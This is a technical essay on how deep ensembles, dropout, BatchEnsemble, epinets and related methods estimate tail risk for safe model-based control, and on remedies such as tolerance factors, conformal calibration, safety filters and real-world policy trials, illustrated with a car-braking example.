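Sampling more models improves a tail estimate only if the samples come from roughly the right distribution. Suppose the costs predicted by plausible models follow a normal distribution, and a method that needs little compute draws samples with the correct mean but half the correct standard deviation. Even with a million samples, the method's 95% quantile is only 0.82 true standard deviations above the mean, and the true cost exceeds it 21% of the time. The true cost exceeds the largest of five draws from the correct distribution slightly less often, 17% of the time.

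A method can also miss a whole group of models. In the late-braking example, 95% of the posterior might lie near a tyre friction of 0.8 and 5% near 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A Gaussian fitted around 0.8 assigns a probability of less than one in a quadrillion to friction below 0.4, so no realistic number of draws would include a slippery road.

### How each method makes a sample

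A deep ensemble trains every member separately, so training time, memory and prediction time all grow in proportion to M. According to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), the researchers who introduced deep ensembles tried 5 to 15 members. Five members clearly improved on a single network, and using more than ten added little. That finding concerns ordinary predictions, not the tail quantiles for which a designer needs 59 independent members.

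Some offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset, train tens or hundreds of critics. They typically use the lowest of the critics' value estimates to steer the agent away from actions that are rare in the dataset. For independent normal estimates, the lowest averages 1.5 standard deviations below the mean with 10 critics, 2.5 with 100 and 3.0 with 500. The number of critics therefore mainly sets how pessimistic the estimate is. Subtracting 2.5 standard deviations from the average of ten critics would be about as pessimistic as taking the lowest of 100, so good results with hundreds of critics are weak evidence that large ensembles estimate a 5% quantile accurately.

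Monte Carlo dropout takes one trained network and switches off a random set of its units at each prediction. Each random set amounts to a different network. As *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes, this requires only one set of parameters, while a deep ensemble costs M times as much to train. But the designer's choice of dropout rate strongly affects the spread. If a layer adds up contributions a₁, a₂ and so on, drops each with probability q and scales up the rest to keep the mean unchanged, the variance of the sum is

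q/(1 − q) × the sum of the aᵢ².

This formula does not include the number of training examples. At a fixed dropout rate, more data changes the spread only by changing the network's weights, and nothing ensures that the spread shrinks at the right speed.

In BatchEnsemble, all members share one set of weights, and each member has two short vectors, r and s, for every layer. A member multiplies the shared weight in row i and column j by rᵢ × sⱼ. A layer with 200 inputs and 200 outputs has 40,000 shared weights, and each member adds 400 numbers. With 59 members, the layer has 63,600 parameters, while 59 separate layers would have 2.36 million. A graphics processor can compute all members in one batch, but the arithmetic still grows with M.

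Laplace and SWAG approximations fit a Gaussian to the weights around a single trained network. The Laplace approximation derives the covariance from the curvature of the training loss, so weights vary little in directions where a small change would make the network fit the data much worse. For a network with 10,000 weights, the full covariance matrix has 100 million entries, so practical versions keep only part of it, such as the diagonal or the last layer. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian) continues training at a high learning rate, records the weights at intervals and computes their mean and an approximate covariance. Once the Gaussian is fitted, both methods can draw thousands of networks without more training, but all the draws lie near one solution. If the slippery-road models form a separate solution, both methods will probably miss it.

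With randomized prior functions, each ensemble member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed network with random weights. Training adjusts the trainable network until the sum fits the data. This cancels the fixed network's effect where data exist, but the fixed network still affects predictions elsewhere. The designer therefore sets much of the spread of predictions in unfamiliar states by choosing the scale of the fixed networks.

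A hypermodel is a network that turns a random vector z into the weights of another network, so each new z gives a new member. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, extend the idea to any network whose prediction depends on a random index z. Their own design, the epinet, is a small network attached to a large one:

prediction = base network(x) + epinet(features of x, z).

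The epinet uses features from inside the base network and contains a fixed random part, as in a randomized prior function. The base network runs once per input, and only the epinet runs again for each z. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) averages over 1,000 values of z for each prediction.

For linear regression with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues prove that the epinet's distribution approaches the exact posterior as the dimension of z grows. In this linear case, the prediction is a weighted sum of the components of z, so its distribution is exactly Gaussian, and the random vectors used in training determine its width. With 8 components, as in one of the experiments, the standard deviation is typically off by about 25% for an input that combines many features. With 30 components, the error is about 13%. Drawing more values of z doesn't reduce this error,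 because it only estimates the same incorrect width more precisely.

| Method | Source of differences | Training | Memory | Each extra sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Seeds, sometimes resampled data | M networks | M networks | One network pass |
| Randomized prior functions | Seeds and fixed random networks | M networks | Up to 2M networks | Up to two network passes |
| BatchEnsemble | Two short vectors per layer | All members together | Little more than one network | One pass, batched with the others |
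| Monte Carlo dropout | Units switched off at random | One network | One network | One network pass |
| Laplace | Gaussian around one solution | One network, then its curvature | One network and a covariance | One network pass |
| SWAG | Gaussian around one solution | One network, for longer | One network and a covariance | One network pass |
| Epinet | Random index z | One large and one small network | Little more than one network | One pass of the small network |

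### Conflicting results for BatchEnsemble

*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) compared BatchEnsemble with deep ensembles and dropout on seven datasets of 397 to 48,842 examples. Three datasets were for tabular classification, two for tabular regression and two for time series tasks. Both kinds of ensemble had ten members, and the tabular networks had two hidden layers of 32 units. On California house prices, BatchEnsemble used 3,704 parameters, the deep ensemble 14,100 and dropout 1,410.

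The team measured log-likelihood, calibration and whether the predictions with the lowest estimated uncertainty were the most accurate. Overall, BatchEnsemble roughly matched the deep ensembles and did better than dropout. It had the best log-likelihood on both time series.

BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble had similar scores but different spreads. For a harder version of the California task, the team moved examples with extreme values of two features from the training data to the test data. On this version, the average variance among members was 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and 0.386 for the deep ensemble. The deep ensemble's spread, measured as the square root of that variance, was therefore 2.3 times as wide.

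BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble both had a root-mean-square error of about 0.18, but their total predicted standard deviations were about 0.33 and 0.65, respectively. Both therefore overstated the typical error, the deep ensemble by more, although a few extreme inputs may dominate these averages. On a shifted speech-sound dataset, BatchEnsemble's members instead disagreed more than the deep ensemble's, so a designer can't correct BatchEnsemble's spread with a fixed multiplier.

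The regression tests by Blørstad and colleagues included extreme quantiles, with prediction intervals whose intended coverage ranged from 2.5% to 97.5%, but they summarized the errors at all levels in a single score. If 19 out of 20 levels were exact and the 97.5% interval covered only 90% of outcomes, the root-mean-square calibration error would be only 1.7 percentage points, even though outcomes would fall outside that interval four times as often as intended.

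Coverage also doesn't measure how far outside an interval an outcome falls. On the shifted California data, a single network had errors three times as large as BatchEnsemble's but the best calibration scores.

In the tabular regression tests, the team replaced the members' combined prediction with one Gaussian of the same mean and variance, which can also understate a tail. If nine members predict a cost of 0 and one predicts 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, the combined prediction's 95% quantile is 10, but the replacement Gaussian's is 6.2.

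The time-series tests most closely resemble simulated dynamics. The networks forecast five steps ahead, and each simulated path used the same ensemble member throughout, as in TS∞. But the series involved no actions, and five steps is short compared with a typical episode.

In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for images. They trained a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10. On ordinary test photographs, BatchEnsemble's log loss was 0.230, close to a single network's 0.237 and well above the deep ensemble's 0.152. On heavily corrupted photographs, disagreement among members was 0.176 for the deep ensemble, 0.088 for dropout and only 0.008 for BatchEnsemble.

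Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small fraction of the weight combinations that independent networks can reach. This alone does not make its members similar, because even so small a set can include weights that are far apart. A second experiment gives stronger evidence of similarity, since four BatchEnsemble members in a small network trained on handwritten digits had almost identical weights and predictions.

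Blørstad and colleagues suspect that BatchEnsemble's members differ little in image networks because these networks reuse the same weights across the whole image. They acknowledge that this does not explain the result on digits, where the network did not reuse weights this way. The inputs of many dynamics models, such as positions and speeds, resemble tabular data more than photographs, so the positive result is more likely to apply to them. A designer can check by training a few independent networks and comparing their spread with BatchEnsemble's on the same states. If BatchEnsemble's members barely differ, 59 of them provide little more information than one.

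### Could one larger network replace the ensemble?

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Taiga Abe and colleagues tested whether an ensemble offers anything that a larger single network does not. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 image classifiers with one wider network. Both had a Brier score (the squared error of the predicted class probabilities) of 0.084 on the usual test set and 0.210 on a newly collected one. The ensemble and the wider network also improved on a single ResNet-18 for much the same images, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.76 on the two sets.

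Abe and colleagues found that ensemble members disagreed more on unfamiliar photographs than on familiar ones. But among images on which the individual members were equally uncertain on average, disagreement was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones. Exact Bayesian inference would still produce more disagreement on the unfamiliar images in this comparison, so the team warns against treating ensemble members as true posterior samples.

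Later theory supports their result for average predictions. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies simplified networks that learn only how to weight random features. When each network has more features than training examples, an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide network. Finite ensembles quickly approach a single network with the same total number of parameters.

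*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) defends the Bayesian interpretation, arguing that a deep ensemble averages exactly over a posterior if the prior is also learned from the data. However, an average over M networks can be exact only if the posterior gives no probability to any other network. If training has not produced a slippery-road model, such a posterior gives the slippery road zero probability.

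Abe and colleagues scored predictions one image at a time, which leaves out an advantage that ensembles can have in planning. With TS∞, an ensemble can represent an error that repeats at every step, whereas a single network with fresh noise at each step cannot, however large it is.

### Scoring several predictions together

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, illustrate the same distinction with two coins. One is fair, and the other is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. For both coins, the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%. The chance of ten heads in a row is 0.1% for the fair coin and 50% for the other. Distinguishing the coins therefore requires a joint prediction, which covers several outcomes together, rather than a marginal prediction, which covers only one.

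The team generated random classification problems with two inputs and between 1 and 1,000 training examples. They scored each method on single labels and on groups of ten. The loss is the average logarithm of the ratio of the observed labels' true probability to their predicted probability, so lower is better.

| Method | Loss on one label | Loss on ten labels together |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
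| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Hypermodel | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.122 | 0.947 |

A method that treats the ten labels as independent should have a joint loss about ten times its loss on one label, or roughly 1.3. Deep ensembles and dropout did no better. Adding prior functions to the ensemble cut the joint loss by a quarter and helped most when training data were scarce. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which randomly samples weights in proportion to their posterior probability if run long enough, had the lowest loss but needed orders of magnitude more computation.

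Adding members to a plain ensemble did not close the gap. In two tests, the way the samples differed mattered more than their number. *Epistemic Neural Networks* reports that an epinet less than twice the size of one ensemble member made better joint predictions on these problems than an ensemble of 100. An epinet with fewer parameters than two networks also beat an ensemble of 100 on ImageNet photographs.

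Joint predictions also matter for decisions. Osband and colleagues used most of the same methods to choose repeatedly among 1,000 actions with unknown rewards. Over 50,000 rounds, the reward each method lost correlated strongly with its joint loss but not significantly with its loss on single labels. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) also finds that the quality of joint predictions correlates highly with performance in decision problems.

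A method can have a good joint score and still estimate a rare hazard poorly. If it estimates a 5% hazard at 1%, its expected log loss rises by only 0.04. By comparison, the gap between the plain ensemble and the one with prior functions was 0.34. Neither the joint-prediction tests nor the BatchEnsemble comparisons include a separate score for the worst 5% of outcomes, so they don't show which method best estimates a 5% tail of episode costs.

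### Why bandit algorithms can use small ensembles

The best theoretical support for small ensembles comes from bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a noisy reward. In a linear bandit, the average reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the action, and the agent must learn the weights. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best action.

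Ensemble sampling keeps M estimates of the weights, each fitted to the observed rewards plus its own random noise. Each round, the agent picks one estimate at random and takes the action that looks best under it. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) proved that M of order d log T is enough for regret to grow roughly as √T, where d is the number of weights and T is the number of rounds. At that rate, running 100 times as many rounds cuts the average regret per round about tenfold.

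*Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) tightened the regret bound to about d^(3/2)√T with an ensemble size of the same order. This matches the bound for Thompson sampling, which draws a new model from the posterior in every round.

These ensembles are small only compared with T. For d = 30 and T = 10,000, *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, 2026) reports similar regret with 553 members for the earlier algorithm and 178 for the new one. Both numbers leave out the constants in the proofs. The theorem of Janz and colleagues includes a factor of 2,000, which would raise 553 to about 1.1 million.

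Hwang and Oh reduce the required ensemble size by redrawing the members' noise whenever the amount of data in some direction has roughly doubled. Their proof then has to control each set of members only until the next redraw, instead of for all T rounds.

An ensemble can also be too small. Janz and colleagues prove that when an ensemble has at most d/2 members, where d is the number of dimensions, there are problems in which the agent has at least a 50% chance of losing at least a quarter of the available reward, however long it learns. The initial random estimates of M members span at most M of the d directions, and the agent only tries actions within that span, so it never learns about the others.

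Above that size, low regret does not require an accurate tail estimate. The proof by Janz and colleagues requires at least a tenth of the members to lie more than 1/40 of a standard deviation above the centre, in every direction and every round. About 49% of normal draws exceed that threshold. For one direction in one round, ten independent members fail to meet the requirement only 0.1% of the time, but they all fall below the 95% quantile 60% of the time. The ensemble has to be much larger than ten because the requirement must hold in all directions and all rounds.

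A value so close to the centre is enough because the algorithm deliberately exaggerates the uncertainty. It scales the noise so that 1/40 of a standard deviation reaches the edge of the region that contains the true weights with high probability. Many members are therefore too optimistic about some actions, so the agent explores those actions and loses some reward. A chance constraint with the spread exaggerated this much would reject nearly every plan, and the share of members predicting a violation would no longer estimate the probability of one.

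Errors in the share of optimistic members also have a limited effect on regret. The bound is inversely proportional to the guaranteed share, so halving that share doubles the bound, but the average loss per round still falls towards zero. But a plan with a 10% violation probability breaks a 5% limit no matter how many episodes follow. A bandit agent that overrates an action can correct its estimate after some low rewards, whereas an agent that underestimates the risk of late braking may have to collide before it discovers the error.

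## What can be done when only five to ten models are available?

Five networks are too few to locate a 5% tail, so a designer needs other information. This could be an assumption about the tail's shape, a physical model, or real trajectories held out from training. Using held-out trajectories relies least on the ensemble being accurate.

Suppose a car is driving at 54 km/h towards an obstacle 20 metres ahead, and five dynamics models predict stopping distances of 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17 metres. The average is 15 metres and the standard deviation s is 1.58 metres. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so each method of setting the safety limit gives a maximum permitted speed.

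### Widening the margin

The simplest remedy is to multiply s by a factor that allows for the small sample.

| Limit | Stopping distance assumed at 54 km/h | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the members | 15.0 m | 62 km/h |
| Worst member | 17.0 m | 59 km/h |
| Plug-in, 1.645s | 17.6 m | 58 km/h |
| Prediction factor, 2.34s | 18.7 m | 56 km/h |
| Tolerance factor (95/95), 4.20s | 21.6 m | 52 km/h |

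The current speed is too high only under the tolerance factor, which lowers the limit by about 6 km/h compared with the plug-in limit. If five more networks brought the ensemble to ten members with the same average and spread, the factor would be 2.91 and the car could drive at 55 km/h, regaining nearly half of that difference.

The prediction factor gives the correct risk only on average over many ensembles, so a designer who will rely on one particular ensemble needs the tolerance factor. Both factors account only for the small number of draws.

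A real ensemble's spread can be wrong by much more than that. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested a published ensemble of five networks that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot. Even for predictions one step ahead, the spread would have to be 6.6 times larger for 68% of the errors to fall within one standard deviation, as expected under a normal distribution. If the spread in the braking example were too small by the same factor, the true 95% quantile would be about 32 metres, far beyond every limit in the table.

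The members of that ensemble share most of their layers, which is one reason for the shortfall. Singh also compared ensembles with and without shared layers on the same four test trajectories. The squared error was 7.6 times what the spread implied when layers were shared and 2.6 times when the networks were fully separate. Training the networks separately is therefore worth the extra compute before applying any correction factor, although four trajectories from one robot are weak evidence for the exact size of the gain.

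### Assuming a shape for the tail

A designer can also fit a curve to the predictions and read the tail off the curve. Extreme value theory suggests the generalised Pareto distribution, because for most common distributions the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold u approximately follow it. If a share p of the models exceeds u, then

P(C > u + x) = p · (1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale and ξ the shape. A negative ξ gives a tail with a maximum, ξ = 0 an exponential tail, and a positive ξ a heavy tail in which extreme values are much more common. Solving for the cost that a fraction δ of models exceeds gives

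quantile = u + (β/ξ) · [(p/δ)^ξ − 1].

In the braking example, we use the median of 15 metres as the threshold, so p = 0.5. The two members above the threshold exceed it by 1.5 metres on average. The table shows four distributions that match both facts.

| Assumed shape | 95% quantile | 99% quantile | CVaR at δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 18.1 m | 19.4 m | 18.9 m |
| Pareto, ξ = −0.5 | 18.1 m | 18.9 m | 18.6 m |
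| Pareto, ξ = 0 | 18.5 m | 20.9 m | 20.0 m |
| Pareto, ξ = 0.5 | 18.2 m | 24.1 m | 23.0 m |

The 95% quantile hardly depends on the assumed tail shape here, because matching the average excess determines the moderate tail. The 99% quantile ranges from 18.9 to 24.1 metres depending on the shape, so at δ = 1% the assumed shape alone determines whether the car may keep its speed. CVaR is already sensitive to the shape at δ = 5%, because it averages over everything beyond the quantile. All these figures are calculated as if the average excess were exactly 1.5 metres, although that value comes from two predictions.

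Five ensemble members are too few to estimate the tail's shape parameter ξ reliably. With n values above the threshold, the standard error of the estimate is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n, so estimating ξ to within about 0.1 takes around 100 such values. A five-member ensemble has only two values above its median. The median is also too low a threshold for the theory to give much support to the Pareto form.

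The shape therefore has to come from knowledge of the system. If the engineer knows that tyre friction cannot fall below a certain value, the stopping distance has a maximum, so a negative ξ is reasonable. None of these curves would help with the late-braking plan, where the dangerous models form a separate group and most small ensembles include none of them.

### Guarding against nearby distributions

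A designer can use a distributionally robust constraint, which must hold for every distribution close to the sample rather than for one chosen distribution. Its effect depends on how the designer measures closeness.

One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The sample gives each of the M members weight 1/M. If another distribution gives them weights q₁ to q_M, its divergence from the sample is

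the sum over m of qₘ · ln(M·qₘ).

The divergence is infinite for any distribution that puts weight on a cost no member predicted. A ball of finite radius therefore contains only reweightings of the existing members, and no reweighting can raise an average, a quantile or a CVaR above the largest prediction. For example, if no member predicts a slippery road, every reweighting gives late braking a risk of zero. The distribution that puts all its weight on the worst of M members has divergence ln M, which is 1.61 for five members. At that radius the robust constraint equals the worst-member rule, and a larger radius changes nothing.

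The Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A ball of this kind does include costs beyond the worst member. Suppose δ is at most 1/M. The cheapest way to break the chance constraint is then to take probability δ from the worst member and move it up to the budget d. A ball of radius r rules this out exactly when

largest prediction + r/δ ≤ d.

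The robust CVaR constraint reduces to the same inequality, because CVaR at such a δ is the largest prediction and probability δ can move by at most r/δ. The result is a worst-member rule with an added margin that grows as δ shrinks, so it becomes stricter for smaller δ, while the plain rule does not.

The radius r is hard to choose. In the braking example, the plan passes at δ = 5% if r is at most 0.15 metres. But five draws from a normal distribution lie on average about 0.55 standard deviations from that distribution, or 0.87 metres if the true standard deviation is 1.58. With r = 0.87, the limit becomes 34 metres and the permitted speed drops to 41 km/h, although the true CVaR would be only about 18.3 metres. At δ = 1%, the same radius gives 104 metres. If a designer picks a smaller radius because the car would otherwise be too slow, r becomes a tuning parameter and the guarantee is lost.

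### Calibrating on real trajectories

The designer can set the margin from real data instead of guessing it. In split conformal prediction, the designer sets aside some real trajectories before training, then measures the trained model's error on each one. The margin is a high quantile of these errors.

For example, the designer records 100 stops that no network trained on. For each one, she computes a score, the distance by which the car overshot the ensemble's average prediction divided by the ensemble's spread. She sorts the scores and takes the one with rank

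k = (N + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up,

which is the 96th smallest for N = 100 and δ = 0.05. If that score is 2.8, the limit in the braking example is 15 + 2.8 × 1.58 = 19.4 metres. Where the members disagree more, and s is 4 metres, the margin grows to 11.2 metres. The ensemble then only has to rank situations by uncertainty, which small ensembles do fairly well, and the data supply the scale.

If the new stop is exchangeable with the 100 recorded ones, meaning that every order of the 101 stops is equally likely, then its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 ranks. It therefore falls among the lowest 96 with probability 96/101, just over 95%. This holds for any networks and any distribution of errors.

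The designer needs at least 19 trajectories for δ = 5% and 99 for δ = 1%, because with fewer, k exceeds N and the margin is infinite. The 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. With 100 trajectories, 44% of sets give a margin that covers less than 95% of future stops, though only 2% give one that covers less than 90%. To be 95% confident that the margin from a particular set covers at least 95% of future stops, the designer can use the largest of 59 scores.

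Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, applied the method to whole trajectories. For each of 100 calibration problems, they executed ten plans that the model considered successful. Each problem's score was the largest gap between the predicted and real states at any time step in any of the ten runs. They then enlarged the obstacles and shrank the goal by the resulting margin, before planning as usual.

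Planners select plans for which the model is too optimistic, and taking the worst of several plans addresses this. In principle, the score covers every plan that the model predicts will succeed, so it doesn't matter which one the planner picks. Ten plans only approximate this, and they already required 1,000 real executions per system.

In a simulated quadrotor with a learned model and random disturbances, the success rate of returned plans rose from about 80% at a target of 30% to 100% at a target of 90%. Without a margin, it was about 55%. With wider margins, the planner more often found no solution. Natraj and colleagues tested no target above 90%. The guarantee holds on average over problems, so plans for a few hard problems could still fail almost every time.

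A designer can instead calibrate each time step separately and add up the error probabilities. Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, do this so that the margin can vary with the state and action. For a 15-step plan with a total error probability of 5%, each step may fail with probability 1/300, which requires at least 299 calibration transitions. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, avoid this addition by scoring each trajectory by its largest weighted step error. The weights allow narrow margins early and wider ones later, when errors have built up.

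### Calibration of an ensemble

These methods calibrate a single learned model. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) combines several calibrated networks, but its ensemble estimates which states are safe and does not predict dynamics. Singh runs a direct test on ensemble dynamics, with mixed results.

Over 100 simulated steps, disagreement among the members of the published robot ensemble ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but only 4.6% of errors fell within one standard deviation. The published code feeds the average prediction back to all five members at every step, which keeps their predictions close together. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, as in TS∞, the share rose to 33%, still about half of what a calibrated ensemble would give.

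The factor needed to correct the spread grew from 6.6 after one step to 31 after 100, so no single multiplier could work. Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each forecast length on nine recorded episodes and tested them on the tenth. This restored the 68% coverage within one standard deviation. Within two standard deviations, coverage after 100 steps was 84% instead of 95%, because large errors were more common than under a normal distribution.

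A margin calibrated in the middle of the distribution can leave more than three times the intended risk in the tail. A designer who needs 95% coverage should calibrate at 95%, but nine episodes with one score each are too few for that. Nobody knows whether the published ensemble was trained on these ten episodes. When Singh trained new ensembles and tested them on episodes held out from training, the multipliers brought coverage close to the target in only 72 of 180 cases, although coverage pooled over all episodes was about right.

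### When the policy changes the data

Exchangeability fails as soon as the agent starts to behave differently. Suppose the calibration stops were made at 50 km/h, with normally distributed errors of mean zero and a standard deviation of one metre. A margin of 1.645 metres then fails in 5% of stops. If the agent later learns to drive at 70 km/h, and the errors grow with the square of speed, their standard deviation becomes 1.96 metres and the same margin fails in 20% of stops. This problem is routine in reinforcement learning because each policy update takes the agent to new states.

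Srinivasan and colleagues give calibration points close to the planned state and action more weight. Their guarantee for one step is

coverage ≥ 1 − δ − the sum over i of wᵢ · Dᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of calibration point i. Dᵢ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the joint distribution of the scores changes if point i and the new point swap places. If every Dᵢ is 0.1 and the weights sum to almost 1, the guarantee falls from 95% to about 85%. The designer usually can't compute Dᵢ, because it depends on the real dynamics in places without data.

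The weights do help flag plans that lead far from all the calibration data, because such plans get an infinite margin. Before rescaling, a calibration point at the planned state has weight 1, and the weight shrinks towards 0 with distance. At δ = 5% the error bound is finite only if these weights add up to at least 19. The theorem also assumes that the visited states are independent of the calibration data, which is hard to reconcile with a planner that uses the calibrated bounds to choose those states.

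Another option is to limit how fast the policy changes. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) study a car whose driving alters how a pedestrian walks. After each update, they collect new trajectories and recalibrate. Before the next update, they widen the margin by the most that the change in control inputs could alter the pedestrian's path. This requires a known limit on how strongly the pedestrian reacts. Their formula for high confidence in one calibration set also requires about 600 trajectories per update at δ = η = 5%, although using the largest of 59 scores would be enough.

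*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) adjusts the margin as new errors come in. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that adaptive methods can give guarantees that hold only on average over time. An agent could then be safe for many days but fail repeatedly just after a policy update. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) keeps the planner inside a region that contains most of the calibration data, which makes exchangeability more plausible but restricts exploration.

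### Using disagreement only to exclude

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents UPSi, a method that uses the ensemble's disagreement to decide where the model is good enough to trust. Inside that region, UPSi ignores the remaining disagreement and simulates only the estimated noise, so it does not estimate any tail from the disagreement.

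For one state variable, the test compares two variances:

certainty ratio = noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance).

The noise variance combines the members' noise estimates, and the disagreement variance measures how far their predicted means lie from the combined mean. UPSi averages the ratio over all state variables and accepts a state and action only if the average reaches a threshold. A threshold of 0.9 allows a disagreement variance of up to one ninth of the noise variance, so the standard deviation of the disagreement can be up to a third of the noise's.

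UPSi then corrects actions like X-MPSC, the worst-member filter described earlier, but uses one tube around the planned trajectory instead of one per member. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every possible outcome under several assumptions. Inside the trusted region, the predicted noise must be at least as large as the real noise, and the merged prediction must have negligible bias. The real noise must have a known maximum, and the designer must know how sharply the dynamics and the noise can change from state to state. The guarantee has no δ because it rules out failure completely if the assumptions hold.

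The ratio of noise variance to total variance can miss dangerous disagreement when the noise is large. Suppose one of five members predicts that a slippery road adds a metre at each step, while the other four predict no extra distance. The disagreement variance is 0.16. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the ratio is 0.61 and the filter rejects the plan. If the standard deviation is 1.5 metres, the ratio is 0.93 and the plan passes, even though the extra distance would add up over many steps while the noise would partly cancel.

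Averaging over variables causes the other problem. The simulated drone has 12 state variables. If the ratio is 0 for one of them and 1 for the other 11, the average is 0.92, above the drone's threshold of 0.9.

The test also depends on a sound noise estimate. Singh found that the published robot ensemble trains on the squared error of randomly sampled predictions, which is smallest when the predicted noise is zero. The disagreement among its models was about 220 times their predicted noise, so the certainty ratio would be almost zero everywhere and the filter would treat no prediction as reliable.

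Frauenknecht and colleagues checked the tube on a cart that balances a pole, using five networks trained on 30,000 simulated runs. They ran the true system 100,000 times from one starting state, and the predicted tube contained the outcomes. This confirms that the tube grows fast enough when the model is accurate. They supplied the necessary constants and assumed that the plan stayed in the trusted region, so they did not test whether disagreement identifies that region correctly.

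They also compared UPSi with X-MPSC in eight training runs per task. UPSi caused fewer violations, especially on the cart-pole and the drone, and earned about the same reward. The table lists UPSi's figures first and gives ranges from the lowest to the highest run.

| Task | Training steps without a feasible plan | Actions changed in evaluation | Seconds per optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.04% / 0.56% | 11–52% / 0–50% | 0.04–0.10 / 0.25–0.96 |
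| Cart-pole | 0.75% / 7.15% | 46–96% / 0–80% | 0.27–1.7 / 0.41–9.1 |
| Drone | 0.42% / 0.65% | 81–100% / 0–39% | 10–26 / 4.7–37 |

UPSi interfered more often, but the equal rewards suggest that its corrections were mostly small or useful. The team tuned UPSi's settings by grid search but took X-MPSC's settings from the original X-MPSC paper, which may favour UPSi somewhat. On the drone, UPSi needed at least 10 seconds per decision and X-MPSC almost 5 seconds, so both filters were too slow to control a real drone.

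The version in this comparison has no formal guarantee. It leaves out the allowance for curved dynamics, checks certainty only along the planned trajectory and not across the tube, and penalizes constraint violations heavily instead of forbidding them. It also replaces the maximum noise with a probability level of 70% for the pendulum, 95% for the cart-pole and 40% for the drone.

These levels apply to an ellipsoid in all state variables together, so they are less alarming than they look. In 12 dimensions, a 40% ellipsoid extends 3.2 standard deviations in any single direction. Under the model's own noise, the chance of crossing one limit at one step is then about 0.07%, compared with 6% for the pendulum. None of these figures includes the risk that the model is wrong. If all five members fail to predict the slippery road, their predictions still agree, and UPSi treats them as reliable.

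### Adding physics

An engineer often knows the form of the equations of motion even when the parameters are uncertain. In X-MPSC, Gronauer and colleagues added such a physical model to each ensemble member's prediction, so the networks only had to learn to correct the model's errors. This cut violations about tenfold even when the parameters were off by 20%. With the physical model, the pendulum had no violations and the drone almost none, and reward did not fall.

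A physical model helps mainly where data are missing, because its equations still give a sensible motion there, while a network can predict almost anything. But if all members share one wrong parameter, their disagreement does not reveal the error it causes.

The designer can avoid this by drawing the parameters at random. Simulating a plan under 1,000 friction values takes little time and no training, so sample sizes of 59 or 1,320, which are impractical with networks, become easy. The draws can include slippery roads even if the robot has never skidded. The risk estimate is only as good as the chosen distribution over friction, and it leaves out any effect that the equations omit. Also simulating each plan with the five networks covers some of those effects.

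### Testing the policy itself

The designer can also test the finished policy on the real system without changing it further. If it completes 59 independent trials without a violation, its violation probability is below 5% with 95% confidence. A limit of 1% takes 299 trials. The same numbers apply to safe predictions by independent models, but the trials bound the risk of the real system, and errors in the ensemble do not affect that bound. To allow for one violation, the designer needs 93 trials for the 5% limit and 473 for the 1% limit.

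The trials must resemble the conditions of use, because 59 stops on one dry road do not measure the risk on wet roads. If each trial takes place on a road drawn at random from those where the car will drive, the test bounds the risk averaged over roads, so a policy that always crashes on 4% of them may still pass.

A good policy can fail the test, just as a good plan can fail under one of 59 models. To pass the 299-trial test reliably, a policy has to be much safer than the limit, since even a 0.1% risk of violation per trial produces at least one violation in 26% of tests.

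Every violation in a real test also does harm. A policy with a 5% risk of violation per trial would cause about three violations in 59 trials, so a designer would first use the ensemble and the physical model to discard clearly unsafe policies. Trials in a simulator are harmless, but they bound only the risk in the simulator.

A designer who tests ten candidate policies and keeps one that passes needs 104 trials of each, rather than the 59 needed when testing only one. The result applies only to the exact policy tested, so the count restarts after any further training.
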